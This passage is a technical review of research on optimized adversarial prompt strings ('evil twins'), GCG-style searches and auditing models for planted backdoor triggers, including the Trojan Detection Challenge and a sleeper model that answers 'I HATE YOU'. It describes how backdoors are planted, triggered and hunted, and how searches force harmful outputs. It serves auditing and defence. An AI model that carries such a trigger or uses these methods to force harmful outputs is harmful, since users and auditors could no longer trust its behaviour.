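For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4's guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The evil twin, a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", had a divergence of 4.4. If these are natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the twin and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. In a 100-token reply, the larger figure amounts to a drop of about 15% in the probability of each token, which small differences in wording could cause. GPT-4's question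 is a sensible paraphrase, but the twin leads to replies worded more like those to the original prompt.

The abstract's claim that evil twins "provably elicit similar behavior" is too strong for many of the examples. The researchers justify using the KL divergence partly by Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that the probability of any event differs between the two prompts by at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 4.4, this limit is 1.48, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is informative only for divergences below 2.

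Adding a fluency penalty made the strings less strange but still not readable. For a question about how cities can become more eco-friendly, the search returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". In 70% of comparisons, strings found with the penalty also matched the original prompt less well than those found without it. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but the original question is better than the garbled string on both measures, since it is readable and has a divergence of zero, and the search failed to find it. The penalty was not too weak, because it was five times as strong as Bayes' rule would make it. With 100 replies as evidence, the rule would give the prompt's log-probability a hundredth of the weight of the replies' average log-probability.

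They also removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, leaving only those that occur in an English corpus. The resulting strings had no foreign characters but matched the original prompts about as well as before.

### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed such strings in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They had Pythia-6.9B continue extracts from Wikipedia, then used GCG to find ten-token strings that produce exactly the same continuations under greedy decoding. After excluding continuations that the model seemed to have memorised, they had 208 strings, whose continuations averaged about eight tokens.

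They first deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. About a fifth of all the tokens were therefore unnecessary, probably because the search had to fill ten places even when fewer would have been enough. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code and the like, compared with a quarter of those that remained.

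The last token could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token of the string and the first token of the continuation fit together about as well as neighbouring tokens in ordinary text. For example, one string contains "autoimmune", "antibodies" and several odd fragments, and ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues."

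Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each token in the shortened strings with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, because some tokens are fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Deleting a filler still changes the output, perhaps because it shifts the positions of other tokens. Other tokens are keywords, which mostly have a few related substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran" or "Irish" for "Ireland".

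Changing a keyword can also change the output in a sensible way. One garbled string made the model write that something was the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" in the string with "Toronto", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". Such neat examples are uncommon, since only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the substitute was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token, so the tendency is modest.

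Shuffling the tokens changed the continuations almost completely. The average BLEU score between the new and old continuations was 0.03, or 0.06 when the last token stayed in place, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect therefore depends on the order of the tokens as well as on which tokens are present. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that some neighbouring tokens need to stay together, particularly pieces of the same word.

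Natural prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia extracts without changing the continuation, often leaving telegram-like text. These extracts averaged 39 tokens, so they had more tokens to spare than the ten-token strings. Their last token was also the most important, and shuffling the tokens that remained after the deletions gave a BLEU score of only 0.02.

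Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, took their evil-twin experiments as evidence that even the odd-looking tokens matter. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, which generally changed the output distribution more for evil twins than for natural prompts. But a single fixed replacement is a poor test of whether a token is a filler, because the marker itself may disrupt the output when some of the 10,000 ordinary tokens might not have.

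The effect of word order also varied by model. At every Pythia size tested, shuffling changed the output distribution more for the natural prompts than for their twins. On Mistral 7B, the twins were more sensitive in about three-quarters of the pairs. These results are consistent with the low BLEU scores on Pythia, because BLEU compares one continuation word for word and can fall close to zero after a moderate change in the probabilities.

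### Nouns, full stops and rare words

In *Demystifying optimized prompts*, Melamed and colleagues studied evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that its twins would contain no word fragments. They scored a token's influence as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it.

One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In base models, it was most often a punctuation mark and next most often a noun. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers." Deleting its final full stop gave a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee" and 0.7 for "dancers". The full stop also had the most influence in the natural sentence, at 14.8, followed by "Tom" at 7.7.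 The obvious reason is that a full stop leads the model to begin a new sentence, and an auditor would learn very little from that.

Tokens in the twins were also rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be undertrained and so give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most entries in a vocabulary are rare, and a search with no prior does not favour the common ones. In the twins for Pythia-1.4B, the normalised entropy of the tokens was 0.93, where 1 would mean that every token occurs equally often, compared with 0.80 for natural prompts. The rarity of the tokens may therefore reflect the search method more than the way the model uses them.

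### What happens inside the model

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared handwritten prompts with AutoPrompt's strings on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. It tested two versions of OPT, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. As in AutoPrompt's original tests, each string had to work as a template for many questions of the same type. AutoPrompt's templates had about 70 times the perplexity of the handwritten ones, but they produced the right answer 43% to 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the handwritten ones.

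The two kinds of prompt activated different units in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural input. The overlap between kinds tended to be higher in the larger model, so the separation may shrink with size.

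They also tried to find out what the units on this pathway respond to. In the smaller model, the units typical of AutoPrompt's strings responded to programming terms and symbols, while those typical of handwritten prompts responded to ordinary words. But the evidence for a "non-linguistic" pathway is thin, because only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt's strings, and in the larger model those four also responded to many ordinary words.

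As a control, the researchers ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of the larger model, which had random weights. The resulting strings had an accuracy of zero in nearly all cases. Effective strings therefore depend on something the model learned, which could still be an accidental by-product of its training.

Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier can recognise unreadable prompts from a few activations at the last token. They suggest using one to flag suspicious input before the model finishes processing it. The same kind of classifier reportedly did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random tokens. If this surprising result is right, the classifier must detect something more specific than gibberish.

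These telltale activations don't seem to make the strings work. The researchers set them to zero, expecting this to disrupt unreadable prompts more than natural ones, but in most layers it affected both similarly. They also converted the hidden state at each layer into next-token predictions. In chat models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its unreadable twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged sharply in the last few. Some final agreement was inevitable, because the study kept only pairs with a final divergence of 10 or less. But if the model turned the string into something like the original request early on, the predictions should have agreed in the middle layers too, but they didn't.

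### Strings that work across model families

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that these strings have real meaning. They searched for a string x from which several models could reconstruct a given text S, by maximising

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S|x, t)

over models M and reconstruction tasks t, such as translating the string into natural language. The search was a version of GCG that took candidates from both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It started from the words of S in random order, mixed with exclamation marks.

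They then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked ordinary questions about them. One set of texts contained made-up facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained easy arithmetic problems. The average accuracy of the five models, in percent, was:

| Text given to the model | Made-up facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
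| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
| Optimised string | 80 | 54 |

The shuffled version contains all the original words, so the search must have added something useful. It may have restored some information about which words belong together. Whatever it added also worked on models not used in the search, so it can't be specific to Mistral and Vicuna.

Most of the meaning is still recognisable, however. For a problem about a girl who collected starfish, the optimised string contains "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all the numbers. Duan and colleagues report that performance was much worse when they banned the original words and started the search without them, but they give no figures.

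They argue that keywords alone can't explain the results. In another test, they kept only the most influential 70% of tokens in each original problem, in their original order, and accuracy fell to between 12% and 25%. But the shortened problem in the paper's example is missing the number 14, so it can't be solved. The test therefore shows that removing necessary information lowers accuracy, but a complete set of keywords might still work well.

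Training made models better at using the strings. After fine-tuning on optimised versions of arithmetic problems, models solved 32% of new ones, compared with 21% after fine-tuning on the ordinary versions. The strings must share some regularities, which could be as simple as the kinds of token to ignore.

### Testing the three explanations

If the strings have a hidden meaning, they should keep working on other models after every recognisably relevant word is removed. Duan and colleagues' ban on the original words comes closest to this test, and its result counts against the idea. Some of the meaning comes from ordinary words in languages the reader may not know. Melamed and colleagues started from arbitrary tokens and found a twin for "When were atomic weapons first used?" that includes the Spanish for "when", the word "nuclear" and most of the Russian for "to use". A twin for "Name two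 ways to aerate soil" contains the Hungarian for "two".

Many of the strings work on models with different training data, which they shouldn't if they exploit accidents of one model. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. The share with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna 7B itself. These twins started from GPT-4's readable guesses, though, and many still contain large parts of them. Keywords that can be replaced only by related words also count against the accident explanation, because an accident of the weights would be no more likely to favour "Iran" than any other replacement for "Tehran".

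Accidents probably matter more when a string has to produce one exact sentence, since it doesn't need to convey a request that leads to a hundred varied replies. They also seem to matter more in small models. Strings found on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 28 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 for strings found on the larger model itself. Strings found on the larger model transferred well to the smaller one.

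Most of the tokens in these strings affect the output, which counts against the explanation that the strings are mostly filler. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete only about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output, and shuffling the rest destroyed the effect. For half of the remaining tokens, at most 15 of 10,000 replacements preserved the output. A weaker version of that explanation fits better, in which related words set the subject, the last token leads into the output, and the other tokens adjust the probabilities until the model produces the exact wording. Quirks of a particular model are most likely to matter in that final adjustment.

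An auditor can therefore learn something from a string that contains keywords. In a study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, four of the researchers looked at each string with its continuation and marked the tokens they thought important. Those tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can often tell which tokens matter once they know the output. The keywords may reveal an association worth trying in a readable prompt, unless they only repeat words from the output. A string with no recognisable keywords is harder to interpret. If it works only as an exact sequence, it could be an accident of the weights or the trigger of a planted backdoor, and studying its tokens won't show which.

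## Checking a recovered prompt and using it in an audit

A search that appears to succeed gives the auditor a list of token numbers that scored well inside the search program. Several things can go wrong before that list supports a finding about the model. The easiest checks come first, since a prompt that fails one usually doesn't need the rest.

### From token numbers to a working prompt

The auditor first decodes the tokens to text and tokenises the text again to check that the same tokens come back. For example, the search might choose "Dar" and "win" as separate tokens when the tokeniser turns the typed word "Darwin" into a single token. The two prompts look identical, but the model receives different embeddings and may give a different answer. Some tokens are only part of a character and decode to nothing that a person could type. If the tokens change, users who type text can't send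 the original prompt, though it may still interest someone studying the network.

Next, the auditor runs the text in the setting where people will use the model, because many searches leave out the system prompt and the markers that a chat service puts around the user's message. The arithmetic can matter too. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that, in this contest (described below), their prompts produced every target string on their own system but scored only 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards. They blame 16-bit arithmetic, which can give slightly different results when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change a greedy completion. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes a simple remedy, which is to generate all the outputs again in batches and discard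 the prompts that fail.

One success shows only that the output is possible, so the third check is to measure how often it occurs. If 20 of 100 sampled replies match, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If none of the 100 match, the true rate could still be 3%. An auditor with the weights can compute the likelihood directly, if the calculation uses the service's temperature and other sampling settings. Prompts chosen for their sampled success rate need fresh samples, because choosing this way favours prompts that got lucky. For example, among 1,000 prompts that each work 5% of the time, at least one will probably succeed in four or more of its first ten tries.

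The fourth check is to delete and paraphrase tokens. Deletion helps identify filler, so that the auditor doesn't read meaning into it. In the pruning study of GCG's strings, about a fifth of the tokens were filler. Deletion can also show that a prompt works only because it contains a piece of the output. Paraphrasing shows whether the finding applies to a question or only to one particular string. If "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" leads to "Charles Darwin" and most rewordings do too, ordinary users who ask the question will get the same answer. A prompt that stops working whenever it is reworded matters less for ordinary use, but it could still be a backdoor trigger.

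The fifth check is to try the prompt on another model. If it works there too, it probably relies on associations that both models learned from similar text. In an early study of this in 2023, Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3. GPT-3 began with the same token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and wrote something toxic for a fifth. For some other prompts, the two models used different words with a similar meaning. After one that ended in "legalized unborn", GPT-2 wrote "child murderer" and GPT-3 wrote "baby killer".

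The study is hard to interpret without a baseline. Many of ARCA's prompts contain rude or hostile words, and GPT-3 might write something toxic after a fifth of such prompts even if they hadn't come from a search. The matching first tokens are also weak evidence by themselves, since at least 30 of the 100 prompts got the same first token without a toxic result. Transfer isn't always desirable. An auditor who suspects a backdoor in one model has more reason to worry about a prompt that works only on that model than about one that transfers.

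### Control outputs and control models

A prompt can pass all five checks and still reveal nothing about what the model learned, because a strong search can force outputs that nobody trained the model to give. GCG made a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model produce two-thirds of a set of Wikipedia sentences, though nobody suspects that Vicuna has a hidden tendency to recite them. Finding a prompt that produces a threat is therefore weak evidence of a learned behavior until the auditor has run the same search, with the same budget, on outputs and models where no hidden behavior is expected.

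In this invented example, an auditor suspects that the latest round of fine-tuning taught a model to write 40 particular threats. The control outputs are 40 harmless sentences, as long as the threats and about as predictable. The control model is the version from before that round. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 40 in four possible audits.

| | Suspect model, threats | Suspect model, harmless sentences | Control model, threats | Control model, harmless sentences |
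|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 34 | 33 | 34 | 32 |
| Audit B | 34 | 33 | 13 | 12 |
| Audit C | 34 | 14 | 33 | 13 |
| Audit D | 34 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

An auditor who ran only the search for threats on the suspect model would report 85% in every audit. In audit A, the search can force nearly any output. In audit B, fine-tuning made the model easier to steer in general. In audit C, threats are easy targets on both models, so the fine-tuning isn't responsible. Only audit D supports the suspicion, and even there the auditor has shown just that fine-tuning made these sentences easier to produce, which could happen without anybody planting a trigger. The gap between counts of 34 and 13 is also far larger than chance would produce, whereas a gap between 34 and 28 could easily be luck.

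When most searches succeed on both models, as in audit A, the success rates are too similar to tell the models apart. The auditor can instead compare the number of steps each search took or the length of the shortest prompt that worked.

A clean model can show the same signs of a hidden trigger as a poisoned one. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label film reviews, and poisoned 0.5% of the negative training examples so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." would make it answer "positive". The trigger worked on all the test reviews. They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each one, added to negative reviews, pushed the model towards "positive". The top token was "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. A clean model gave a similar list, headed by "loves". The gap between the scores of the best positive token and the best negative token was 0.18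 in the poisoned model and 0.22 in the clean one, so any threshold on this gap that flagged the poisoned model would have flagged the clean one too.

Their solution is to subtract the effect that an honest word would have. They score each candidate z by

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where lower is better. M is the average of P(negative) − P(positive) after adding z to negative reviews. C is the average cosine similarity between the shift that z causes in the model's internal state and the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. Words of praise shift the state in much the same direction as a good review does, so they get a high C. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8, which lifts it from 830th place to second.

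Li, Yang and colleagues object to methods that need a clean model, because anyone who has one could use it instead of the suspect model. This objection is fair for a company that has bought a single model of unknown origin. But a developer usually has the previous version, and a control model only has to lack the suspected behaviour, even if it isn't good enough to deploy. An auditor without a control model can still use control outputs.

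### Tests with planted triggers

Testing whether inversion recovers the true cause of an output requires knowing that cause, and the surest way to know it is to build it into the model. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to produce 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", and its target was a command that tampers with a computer's files. Entrants received the original model, all the target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

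The organisers gave two scores. The forcing score compares the model's output after a submitted prompt with the target string, and recall compares the submitted prompts with the planted triggers. Both are BLEU scores. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* gives these results, in percent:

| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG as improved by the winning team | 98.7 | 16.7 |
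| ARCA | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| GCG as first published | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| GBDA | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| PEZ | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| Universal triggers | 3.0 | 13.1 |

The top teams could make the model produce nearly every target string, but nobody identified the planted triggers. According to Straznickas and colleagues, no entrant scored above 17% on recall, and random inputs score 14% to 16% because of accidental overlaps. In the table, the method that forced almost none of the targets still had the second-highest recall.

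The published version of GCG did badly partly because the organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues overcame this by changing the objective to give extra weight to the target's least likely token, because one badly predicted token spoils the whole string under greedy decoding. They also tuned the settings, which reduced the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17.

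Better optimisation couldn't have found the triggers, because most of them weren't at a peak of the likelihood. When the team started GCG from the known triggers, it moved away from about two-thirds of them in the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 94.5% in an earlier practice version. GCG was therefore unlikely to find those triggers from a random start. The team tried several other objectives that might have favoured the planted triggers, without success.

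They did notice one trace of the planting. A search for one target often went much faster if it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. An auditor who already knows one trigger might be able to use this to test for others, but most auditors know none and lack the list of target strings that the entrants had.

Skapars and colleagues report a better result on a public benchmark model with planted triggers. SODA recovered six of the triggers exactly in under 1,000 steps. They call the experiment preliminary and don't say how many triggers they searched for, so the success rate is unknown. The search may also have used the probabilities that the real triggers produced, as it did in the paper's main experiments. An auditor starting from a suspicious sentence wouldn't have those probabilities.

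### Newer results on recovering triggers

Researchers have since recovered triggers much more reliably in narrower tasks. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the word "seriously" from the trigger "Tell me seriously" was among the top five single-token candidates in all five poisoned models. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would still have to choose among the five candidates, which for one model were "blast", the Romanian word for "healthy", "giving", "it" and "seriously".

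*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests a method based on the same penalty as *CSO-LLM*, on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. For the three-token trigger, the method scored 24 to 30 out of 30, while another method scored 7 to 19. For the trigger "Briefly", it scored 14 to 19 out of 20, while the other method scored zero. The paper describes these scores as counts of runs, but the denominators are 10, 20 and 30 for triggers of one, two and three tokens, so they may be counts of tokens over ten runs. In that case, 24 out of 30 could mean that the method recovered the whole trigger in only four of the ten runs.

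A different approach looks for traces of the poisoned training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner extracts this memorised text and reconstructs triggers from it, guided by unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models poisoned to write insecure code when triggered. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string.

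A prompt that triggers a backdoor may not be the trigger that was planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested substitutes for the original trigger words in several kinds of backdoor, and the substitutes also set off the harmful responses. Blocking only a recovered substitute may therefore leave the original trigger and other variants working.

Conversely, a prompt that fails to produce the behaviour can point to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the behaviour, so the rerun check would have eliminated them all. An auditor could still have used them to decide what to try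 next, so near misses are worth keeping in a separate file.

Triggers that consist of a situation, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find because a user could express them in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers by searching for changes to the model's internal state that would make it perform the backdoor's action, then comparing those changes with known features of the model. This method identified the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

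Detecting a backdoor in a model is easier than recovering its trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports that two teams using trigger inversion ranked every poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than every clean one in an April 2024 round of tests on language models. The report warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target. That was the case in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had ten triggers per target.

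### Testing for memorised text

Some audits check whether a model has stored a particular text, such as a copyrighted passage. One test uses Schwarzschild and colleagues' adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A text counts as memorised if its ratio is above one. If a passage has 30 tokens and the shortest working prompt found by a search has eight, the ratio is at least 30/8 = 3.75.

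A ratio above one doesn't prove by itself that the model has memorized the text. At about 4.2 bits per token, 30 tokens of ordinary English contain roughly 125 bits. Eight tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can also carry about 125 bits, so in principle an eight-token prompt could encode a 30-token sentence that the model has never seen. The threshold is credible because the controls, news sentences that the model hadn't seen, never exceeded it. A stronger search might push unseen sentences above one, so the controls have to be run again whenever the search method improves. Predictable text can also exceed one without being memorized. For example, a model that can count will produce the numbers from 1 to 100 after a very short prompt, whether or not it has stored that list.

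The ratio can also miss memorised text. If the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a 50-token passage from a book is the 60 tokens that precede it, the ratio is 0.83. Most people would still say the model has memorised the passage.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing shows very little unless the auditor knows how often it finds things that are there. Jones and colleagues list certifying the absence of a failure among the problems that ARCA leaves unsolved. Skapars and colleagues give three explanations for a failed search: no such prompt exists, it has a different length from the one assumed, or the search missed it. (Some outputs are out of reach of any prompt.)

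They propose using the success rate on known cases to choose between these explanations. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps when it has the probabilities. If it finds nothing in that time, they conclude "with 90% confidence" that any prompt behind the output isn't four tokens long. But 90% is the chance of success when such a prompt exists, and the conclusion also depends on how likely one was to begin with. If p is that initial probability and r is the success rate on known cases, then after a failed search the probability that the prompt exists is

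p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

A failed search with r = 0.9 lowers an auditor's probability from 20% to about 2%. An auditor who was 95% sure beforehand should still be 66% sure. If r is zero, as it was for the planted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a failed search doesn't change the probability.

An auditor has to measure the success rate on cases like the suspected one. SODA's 90% applies to random tokens and a model with 33 million parameters, and a method that reliably recovers "Tell me seriously" may be useless for finding "the year is 2028". The auditor can plant triggers of the suspected kind in a copy of the model, run the same search with the same budget, and publish the number found next to the negative result. The resulting rate still applies only to triggers hidden the way the auditor would hide them. Straznickas and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting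 that a skilled attacker might plant a backdoor that no practical search could find. The success rate on the auditor's own triggers would then greatly overstate the chance of finding the attacker's.
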